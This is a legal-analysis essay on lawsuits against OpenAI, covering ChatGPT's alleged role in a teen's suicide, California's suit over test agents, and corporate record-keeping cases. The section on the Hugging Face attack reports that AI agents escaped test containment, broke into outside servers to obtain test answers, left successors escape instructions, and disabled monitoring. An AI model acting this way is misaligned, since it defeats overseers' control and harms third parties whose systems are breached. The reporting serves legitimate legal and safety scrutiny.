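The complaint offers little about Sutskever's resignation beyond its timing. Leike gave reasons for his, but they concerned the company's priorities and a shortage of computing power for his research, and his team did not work on suicide prevention. His statement might also be inadmissible to prove that safety had slipped, because California has no direct equivalent of the federal hearsay rule that allows employees' statements about their work to be used as evidence against their employer.

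Altman's reply to Leike is easier to use, because Altman is a defendant. He wrote, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Lawyers in two later suits interpreted this in opposite ways. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "agreed" with Leike and then broke his promise. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) calls the same words "hollow assurances". A jury could reasonably read them as politeness about a colleague's resignation, and they are too general to show that Altman knew of a danger to suicidal users.

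### Moderation scores and what a company knows

OpenAI has software that scores messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. According to the Raines, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The final photograph Adam uploaded, which showed the means he used, scored zero. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

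The zero risk score helps the Raines prove that the safeguard was defective, but it makes it harder to argue that the system recognised the danger in the photograph. They can answer that ChatGPT's written replies showed it had understood Adam, and that months of earlier flags made the photograph's meaning obvious.

It is also unclear when the scores were calculated. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam in real time, but they don't explain how they would have obtained internal logs before discovery. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. Scores produced that way would show what OpenAI could have detected, but only its own logs can show what it did detect and whether any employee saw it.

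That last point may determine how useful the scores are as evidence. OpenAI's employees may not have known about Adam, just as Tesla's may not have read the logs of George McGee's lockouts. The Raines' better argument is that OpenAI built a detector and chose not to connect it to anything that would end a conversation or alert a parent. Someone at OpenAI made that choice, and there may be a record of it.

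They compare this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to reproduce protected books. The comparison shows that OpenAI could train firm refusals, but the refusals they quote did not end the conversation. It therefore better supports a design in which ChatGPT declines to discuss suicide methods than one in which it ends the chat.

OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death, Claims Journal reported. Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and said it had filed the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

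The 100 referrals are evidence that safeguards operated, and Adam's history makes causation harder to prove. But the referrals also suggest that the product repeatedly identified a suicidal user. A jury would want to know what followed each one. If ChatGPT gave Adam a crisis line and then returned to discussing suicide methods, the referrals would help the Raines as much as OpenAI.

### When a model breaks its own specification

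The February 2025 specification prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the Raines have described the chats accurately, GPT-4o broke that rule and arguably departed from its intended design. The Raines could therefore have claimed a manufacturing defect, but they didn't.

There is a good tactical reason for the Raines to leave out a manufacturing defect claim. They allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that Adam's death was not a glitch. To prove a manufacturing defect, they would have to argue nearly the opposite, that OpenAI meant the model to be safe and it malfunctioned. That would make liability easier to establish but undercut their claim for punitive damages. They still come close to that argument when they say that consumers expect safety features to "function as intended".

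A harmful reply that OpenAI's Model Spec forbids could be called a manufacturing defect, because it seems to differ from the intended result in the way *Barker* described. Altman told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that the company writes the Model Spec to show "how we intend for the model to behave". According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer has also called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", which suggests that it fell short of what its makers wanted.

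The opposing argument is stronger. A factory builds a car from its blueprints, whereas OpenAI trains a model on examples and feedback, hoping that the result will follow its specification. The product is the trained model, and Adam's copy was presumably the same as everyone else's. If a carmaker wants its brakes to stop a car in 40 metres and every car takes 60, the brakes have a design defect, even though nobody intended the longer distance.

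Treating every breach as a manufacturing defect would also penalise developers for writing clear rules. A company that promised its chatbot would never discuss suicide methods would be strictly liable whenever the chatbot did so, while one that promised only to "try to be helpful" would rarely break its promise. When two rules conflict, as the Raines say OpenAI's did, the developer may not have intended any single behaviour from which the model could depart.

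Random variation in a chatbot's answers is better understood as a risk of the design than as a manufacturing defect. A chatbot can give a safe reply and a dangerous one to the same question, so a rare bad answer looks a little like a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked lens on one mower in ten thousand. But the developer chose a system whose answers vary, and the same trained model produced both replies.

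| Cause of the harmful reply | Best legal fit |
|---|---|
| The specification itself calls for the behaviour | Design defect |
| Training fails to make the model follow the specification | Design defect |
| The model usually complies but occasionally breaks a rule at random | Probably a design defect, though a manufacturing claim is arguable |
| A server runs a corrupted copy or the wrong version | Manufacturing defect |

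A breach may also support a claim that needs neither label. If OpenAI tells the public that its model won't encourage self-harm while knowing that it often does, a user or a state could sue for deception. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also lets a jury infer a defect without identifying its type when a product fails in a way that ordinarily indicates one. That rule works well for a car that suddenly loses its steering but less well for a chatbot, because jurors have little experience of how often a chatbot without a defect fails.

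No court appears to have decided how a published behaviour specification bears on a manufacturing defect claim over a language model. Jurors in *Lee*, a case over Tesla's Autopilot, rejected a manufacturing defect claim, and the judge in *Benavides* dismissed one, but neither outcome depended on such a specification. Until a court decides the question, a specification is likely to matter most as evidence in a design defect case, where it can show what the developer foresaw, what users could expect and which safer behaviour the developer thought achievable.

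### The suits in late 2026

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve California suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines, who had filed the oldest suit, and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another, opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence and avoids inconsistent rulings, but it can delay a family whose suit was ahead of the others.

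Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge was assigned. During the stay, the parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes in good faith, but could not file discovery motions or continue challenges to the pleadings. The plaintiffs therefore could not ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce its launch emails or test results. Since then, the proceeding does not appear to have produced a public ruling on the merits, a trial date or an order to disclose internal safety documents.

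Discovery can be intrusive for the plaintiffs too. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". A company that blames a death on other causes has some reason to look for witnesses who knew the person, though a guest list is an imprecise way to find them.

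The number of suits is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, and its co-counsel filed four more in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. In federal court in Florida, OpenAI is trying to end a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). As in *Raine*, the first argument depends on whether a company knows what its users have typed when no employee has read it.

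Also on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims.

In the eight October suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They say it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and they cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app. They also rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers.

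In *Raine*, the plaintiffs use a specification or a system card mainly to show how OpenAI designed and tested the model. Because the states focus on deception, they can treat the same document as a promise to consumers and compare it with what the company knew when it published it. This makes a reassuring safety document riskier for OpenAI if internal tests contradicted it, and more useful if they supported it. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate count over how the company tests such agents.

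## California's suit over OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over how it tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. In the suit, which centers on the Hugging Face attack, the state alleges that OpenAI knew its tests were unsafe and told the public otherwise. The state's evidence is largely test and incident records, several of which OpenAI chose to publish.

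### The attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, agents running on those models got past the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, but OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

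The state alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that it lasted roughly two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published the same two agent counts in August after an independent investigation.

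### A suit about business practices

Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It is not a product liability case. Product liability would fit badly because OpenAI had not sold these models, just as Uber had not sold its test car, and the state isn't an injured user.

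The state doesn't generally have to prove intent under the Unfair Competition Law, since a company can mislead the public with a statement it believes. But judges setting penalties under that law must consider, among other things, how wilful the misconduct was. Knowledge can matter for public nuisance too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court required proof that paint makers had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was hazardous. A judge may not demand the same proof against an AI developer, but the state has pleaded as if it expects to need it. The first factual allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards.

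Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, along with any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. The two would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if the judge counted 80 escapes, but $5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users. The state could therefore win far more money by proving deception than by proving that the tests were dangerous. The best evidence of deception would be a difference between what OpenAI published and what its records showed at the time.

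### Signs, policies and warnings

California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", as Florida did in its chatbot suit. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

Those two verbs describe different states of mind. If an engineer saw an alert and dismissed it, the state has evidence of knowledge, but if nobody looked, it has evidence of poor monitoring, which is closer to Toyota's missing code reviews. The state evidently doesn't know yet which happened, and OpenAI's alert logs and staff messages would probably show which. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. This supports its claim of ignorance, but it is also an admission that its monitoring had missed hundreds of agents.

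A group of Republican attorneys general had already cited press reports of more specific warnings. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, these included an agent that left future versions of itself instructions for escaping internal restrictions, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. If OpenAI's records confirm that the agent left those instructions and show that managers knew about it before July, California would have much better evidence than a missed alert, because the company would have known of almost exactly the danger that later occurred.

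Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on severe risks. A company's own policy is useful evidence because it shows that the company thought a precaution worthwhile and achievable. Relying on it can penalise developers for writing ambitious rules, as a manufacturing defect claim based on OpenAI's Model Spec would. That objection is weaker in a deception case, because OpenAI chose to make the promise in public. OpenAI had also made promises to Bonta's office. Less than nine months before the attack, Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that safety would be a priority.

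The state is less convincing when it objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models. *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this because it needed to measure what the models could do, which is a sensible reason. Testers can't measure hacking skill in a model that refuses to hack, much as Ford couldn't learn how a fuel tank fails without crashing cars. But a developer that removes a model's safeguards depends more on the test environment to contain it. The most important document in the case may therefore be a safety assessment of that environment, if OpenAI wrote one before July. A careful assessment that turned out to be wrong would still be good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

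Bonta adds that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Tesla could say that a regulator had rejected the safety board's warning, but OpenAI would struggle to dismiss warnings it gave itself. However, the warnings are general. AI-powered attacks also include those by criminals who use chatbots to write malicious code, and a company that fears such attacks doesn't necessarily expect its own agents to break out of its tests.

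Two later OpenAI publications are more specific. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came after the attack, so they prove little about what OpenAI knew in July, but they are better evidence about any risky tests it ran afterwards.

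### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to the state, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

The gap looks bad for OpenAI, but its meaning depends on facts that are not public. Radar Digital points out that an incident need not be a successful attack. More than 50 undisclosed incidents might include serious break-ins, or they might mostly involve agents that briefly reached a website they shouldn't have.

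The dates matter even more. Suppose OpenAI's internal log listed 29 incidents when it published its 27, and a later search of old test records raised the total to 80. The gap between 27 and 80 would be a sign of a thorough search. If the log already listed 80 and a manager cut the public list to 27, the same gap would be strong evidence of deception. Toyota's criminal case was like the second example, because the company's own tests contradicted its public assurances about a recall.

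The total is also weak evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack, because the state alleges that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since then. The total is more useful for the nuisance claim. Bonta wants a court to order changes, so it helps him to show that the danger is continuing and was not limited to one week in July.

### The subpoena

Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI's response consisted of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, in a passage quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’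 summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. It may have had good reasons to withhold material, such as privilege or the risk of revealing unfixed security holes. Seven weeks is also not long to answer a large request. The redactions are harder to explain because people outside the company had already received those messages, although OpenAI may have wanted to protect the recipients' names.

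Resisting the subpoena may gain OpenAI little, because the state can now demand the same records in discovery and tell the judge that OpenAI withheld them. OpenAI can't plausibly claim that it didn't expect litigation, because in August a coalition of attorneys general from other states sent it a letter demanding that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI would have difficulty passing off any deletion after that letter as routine.

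### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has defended itself mainly by pointing to what it did after the attack. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson said it had also created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which models act against their instructions.

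This is substantial evidence of good faith after July. It has less bearing on what OpenAI knew when it began the tests, because a company can respond well to an accident it carelessly caused. The state also cites OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models from September 25 to October 1. OpenAI could present the pause as proof that it would accept delay for safety, while Bonta could say that six days was too short to fix much. A written explanation of why OpenAI resumed training, and what it had changed by then, would help a judge choose between these interpretations.

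The spokesperson also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. A suit that four nonprofits had filed four days earlier against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX supports this. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that AI models at several companies acted outside human control, including an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

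The argument that no lab could reliably contain its agents resembles the defence that helped Tesla in *Banner*, where the appeal judges gave great weight to industry standards. If the argument is true, OpenAI looks less reckless. But a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable, and rivals' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI told the truth about its own oversight.

### What makes an incident report credible

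Much of Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. California's hearsay rules generally let a plaintiff use a company's authorised statements against it, so the state can quote the August technical report as evidence of what happened. OpenAI would have more trouble introducing the same report in its own defence. Developers' lawyers might reasonably conclude that their clients should publish less.

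That conclusion is too simple, because Hugging Face discovered the July attack first, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret. Companies face a harder choice about reporting incidents that no outsider has noticed, such as agents disabling monitoring inside OpenAI. A company that reports one of these gives up a real chance of escaping blame, which makes the report much better evidence of honesty. Bonta used OpenAI's disclosure of the disabled monitoring against it anyway. If judges give companies no credit for such reports, developers will have the least reason to publish the incidents that only they can reveal.

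| Feature | Points to good faith | Points to concealment | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company reports before outsiders find out | It reports only after a victim or journalist does | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, which announced the attack on July 21 and published its technical report on August 26 |
| Completeness | The company defines an incident and says how many it left out | It omits the worst cases without saying so | 27 public incidents out of more than 80; the severity of the rest is not public |
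| Outside authorship | The author sees raw logs and controls the conclusions | The company limits the evidence or edits the findings | OpenAI commissioned and published an independent report |
| Match with internal counts | The public total agrees with the internal log on that date | The log was already much longer | The dates of the internal counts are not public |

Whether a report matches OpenAI's internal counts should carry the most weight, because this directly tests whether OpenAI was honest. An early report can still mislead, and a company can leave out minor incidents for good reasons if it explains its threshold for including them. An outside author helps only if that author can check the company's account, and NASA's engineers could not fully check Toyota's.

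OpenAI's August report contains some damaging details. Radar Digital says it describes agents running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gaining full administrative access to one. Admissions like these usually make a report more believable, but Hugging Face could have checked them against its own records, so OpenAI had little to gain by leaving them out.

Reports written after an accident also can't replace assessments that a company promised to publish beforehand. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Any of these assessments that OpenAI did write could show how it judged the danger. If it wrote none, even a frank account of the July attack wouldn't provide that evidence.

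In a November 22 newsletter, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). By early December, neither a formal answer from OpenAI nor a ruling appeared to be public. If OpenAI first asks the judge to dismiss the suit, the records behind the two incident counts may not emerge until discovery.

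## Controlled wording, legal privilege and deleted messages

Discovery can expose almost anything employees write, so companies have a reason to control their records before anyone sues. General Motors gave engineers a list of words to avoid. Meta's lawyers advised researchers to change their work on teenage users. OpenAI fought to keep lawyers' messages about deleted datasets private, and has accused its rival xAI of telling staff to use apps that erase their messages. The GM example comes from a settlement with a safety regulator, and the others come from suits over consumer protection, copyright and competition, but similar rules on privilege and preservation apply in product liability cases.

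### General Motors' list of words to avoid

In February 2014, GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and anti-lock brakes, and the airbags might not deploy in a crash. GM had known about the stalling for almost a decade by then. The recall grew to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports a toll of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

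NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, investigated the delay and obtained GM's internal documents, including slides from a January 31, 2008 training session for interior-trim engineers. It published the slides as an attachment to the settlement, the *Consent Order* (2014).

One slide listed "judgment words" that engineers should keep out of reports and presentations. The list included absurd terms such as "Kevorkianesque", "grenadelike" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also words that a safety engineer can hardly do without, such as "dangerous", "failure" and "serious". The next slide offered replacements.

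| Word to avoid | GM's replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10mm |
| Bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |

GM had legitimate reasons for some of this. The next engineer learns more from "broke and separated 10mm" than from "failed". GM also compared good and bad comments about faults from employees who drove company cars. One bad comment was "Dangerous ... almost caused accident". In a good one, the driver reported that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, which is far more useful for finding the fault. GM told engineers to follow up every risk they identified until someone had dealt with it.

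The replacement for "defect" is much harder to defend, because a part with a design defect does perform to design. Engineers who followed the guidance could report a manufacturing fault, but they had no approved phrase for a dangerous design.

Other slides suggest that GM was thinking about lawsuits as well as clarity. Under the heading "State only the Facts", its trainers quoted a 2000 memo in which a Ford engineer recommended a campaign to fix vehicles with painted handles. The quoted sentence contains no lurid or emotional language, and a defence lawyer would dislike it mainly because it proves that someone at Ford wanted to fix the vehicles.

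GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His 2014 report includes a clearer example of wording that obscured a danger. In 2005, a quality manager used the word "stall" in a draft bulletin about the ignition problem. GM's product investigators removed the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), and staff told Valukas that it might have drawn NHTSA's attention. Dealers and the regulator instead read about the "potential for the driver to inadvertently turn off the ignition". The word was removed more than two years before the training session, so the slides can't have started the habit.

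Valukas also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Many committees kept no clear record of who had attended or what they had decided. Valukas could not find a lawyer who had told employees not to take notes, or a document containing that instruction. At Toyota, by contrast, managers ordered staff not to put a cancelled fix in writing.

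It is hard to know how much any of this delayed the recall. Valukas put much of the blame on ignorance. For years, GM's engineers did not realise that turning the switch also disabled the airbags, so they treated stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", as ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* recounts. Blunter language would not have taught them how the airbags worked, but it might have led someone to ask sooner.

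GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect within the five working days the law allows. It paid $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations, plus $7,000 a day for answering NHTSA's questions late. Both fines were for lateness and did not cover the wording advice in the slides. To address the slides, GM had to train employees to discuss defects openly, and it had to expressly disavow statements that diluted the safety message. That commitment has no end date, although most of the order expired after three years. In remarks on the settlement, NHTSA (2014) called the discouraged words essential for engineers who need to tell their superiors about a suspected problem.

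The list also made GM's other records less valuable as evidence. A calmly worded engineering report is normally some evidence that its author saw no serious danger, but it is much weaker evidence if her employer had told her not to use the word "dangerous".

### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

In October 2023, the District of Columbia sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under the District's consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from lawyers. The District's lawyers told Meta that the documents might be privileged, and Meta took them back. The District then asked the judge, Yvonne Williams, to rule that it could use them anyway.

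*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes the documents, which Williams had read privately. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. In another, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms because of litigation risk. The last concerned legal advice on a presentation the researchers planned to give Meta's executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

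The presentation is especially relevant because a company's liability for punitive damages often depends on what its senior people knew. A lawyer who trims a report to executives limits what a jury can later read, but also limits what the executives learn while they can still act on it.

The District argued that Meta had waived its privilege, partly because its president of global affairs had publicly denied in 2021 that the company had hidden research it commissioned. Williams rejected this argument because the denial had not revealed any legal advice. A company can therefore discuss its research in public and still keep its lawyers' comments on that research private.

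She accepted a different argument, based on the *crime-fraud exception*. Privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, who can then talk them out of breaking the law. It does not protect advice that a client seeks to commit a crime or fraud. The District had to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had used its lawyers for that purpose. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research while Meta was already facing a related federal case. In October 2025 she ruled that this was enough and ordered Meta to produce the documents within seven days.

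Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and Williams wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if that is true, it does not fully answer the allegation, because lawyers can block a study before it produces any findings.

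The ruling's weak point is that Williams did not name a specific crime or fraud. She relied on older decisions that extend the crime-fraud exception to "other" misconduct inconsistent with the legal system. *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, criticises her for this and argues that companies depend on candid legal assessments of risk.

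Researchers sometimes describe a correlation as a cause, and a lawyer is right to ask them to correct it. Such advice is routine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Meta, cites a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating the "Internal Document from Hell". Candid legal advice can protect customers if someone acts on it. In the summer of 2013, GM's lawyers received an evaluation warning that a jury might award punitive damages because GM had done essentially nothing about the ignition problem for nine years. Senior attorneys did not pass the warning to the general counsel, and GM began the recall the following February.

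Still, according to Williams, the first two documents advised removing claims because a regulator might read them, which is different from removing claims because the evidence doesn't support them.

In January 2026, however, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The order's title refers to "Four Meta Documents", so they were probably the same ones. But the same court had refused in December 2025 to stop a former Meta researcher from discussing information the company considered privileged (Eslinger, 2025, *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*).

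Meta also asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's order before the case ended. The court refused in July 2026 because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That standard is demanding, so the court could leave the order in place without agreeing with it. A company facing similar suits in many courts can't count on privilege, because a document that one judge protects may be one that another orders disclosed.

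On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety settlement* (2026). In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta described the deal as building on its longstanding efforts to support teenagers. It promised daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off and said its apps would block them at night by default. The states had accused Meta of designing addictive products for children, which is a much broader claim than hiding research, so the payment shouldn't be attributed to four documents alone.

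### OpenAI's deleted books and the good-faith waiver

Authors and publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. As Stein recounts in *Opinion & Order* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the plaintiffs, who say the recovered versions are incomplete.

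The plaintiffs want to know why OpenAI deleted the books, because its state of mind could greatly change what it owes. A company can infringe copyright without meaning to, but damages depend partly on intent. The usual maximum is $30,000 for each work. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000, and if the company proves it reasonably believed it was acting legally, a judge can award as little as $200. For 10,000 books, those figures come to $300 million, $1.5 billion and $2 million.

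The plaintiffs obtained the ordinary staff messages first. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the Slack messages and emails they had requested, including some about deleting the Library Genesis material. She found that these messages and emails did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Including a lawyer in a business discussion does not by itself make it privileged.

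Messages to and from OpenAI's lawyers were a harder question, and the company weakened its position by changing its explanation for deleting the datasets. In March 2024, its outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025, one of its in-house lawyers testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it. That June, OpenAI tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that left out "non-use". In July, it told the plaintiffs that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

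Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion. She had read a sample of the messages and thought them "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein set her order aside on February 6, 2026. Their most important disagreement was about good faith, and it can be followed in steps:

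1. Privilege normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice private.
2. A defendant can't use that advice to defend itself and also hide it. If an executive testifies that he thought downloading the books was legal, the plaintiffs may fairly ask what his lawyers had told him. Lawyers call this an *at-issue waiver*.
3. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had infringed their copyrights wilfully, and OpenAI denied it.
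4. Wang reasoned that denying wilfulness amounts to claiming good faith. On her view, OpenAI had put its state of mind at issue and waived the privilege.
5. Stein held that this was legally wrong. The plaintiffs have to prove wilfulness, and a defendant that denies it is only making them do so.

Stein has the better argument. Infringement can be neither wilful nor innocent, as a federal appeals court had already recognised. If jurors decided that the plaintiffs had not proved wilfulness and OpenAI had not proved innocence, the ordinary limit on damages would apply. Under Wang's rule, plaintiffs could also get access to a defendant's legal files simply by alleging wilfulness, unless the defendant stopped contesting the allegation.

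Stein also rejected her other grounds. "Non-use" is a fact about the datasets, so mentioning it revealed no legal advice. He called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and said it was improper for OpenAI to instruct a witness not to answer one question, but did not think this justified taking away the privilege. Both judges refused to apply the crime-fraud exception that Williams had used against Meta.

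To keep its messages private, OpenAI had to tell Stein that it would not argue that it had believed its conduct was legal. The table shows what it can still do under his ruling.

| What OpenAI does at trial | Effect on privilege |
|---|---|
| Denies that it infringed wilfully | None |
| Argues that copyright law permits its use of the books | None |
| Disputes wilfulness with facts unrelated to its beliefs about the law | None |
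| Has employees testify that they thought their conduct was legal | Waives privilege over legal advice on that subject |

A developer in a product liability case could face a similar choice. An engineer can usually testify that she thought a product was safe without exposing legal advice, because her belief is about the product and not the law. But if the company's lawyers ran the safety review and the company wants jurors to hear that the review was reassuring, it would probably have to disclose the review. If it claims privilege instead, it may lose its best evidence of good faith.

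### Auto-deleting messages and the duty to preserve

Companies can lawfully delete most old messages. Doing so reduces storage costs, removes the customers' personal information that old files often contain, and leaves less for hackers to steal. A company that deletes all chats after 90 days, whatever they contain, is not choosing particular messages to hide.

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant records. This usually means telling the people involved to keep their messages and switching off automatic deletion for them. A serious injury or a letter from a lawyer can be enough to start the duty, but a general worry that something might be illegal usually is not. In the copyright case, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had wrongly destroyed evidence by deleting the books despite "substantial legal uncertainty". Wang found this insufficient, and Stein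 thought her conclusion reasonable.

The duty to preserve evidence often begins earlier for the side that plans to sue, because it knows about the lawsuit before its opponent does. OpenAI relied on this point in a separate antitrust suit in federal court in Texas, in which Elon Musk's companies xAI and X accuse it of trying to thwart competition. On February 2, 2026, OpenAI told the court that xAI had directed employees to use "ephemeral messaging tools", which delete messages after a set time, even though xAI was planning to sue (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026)).

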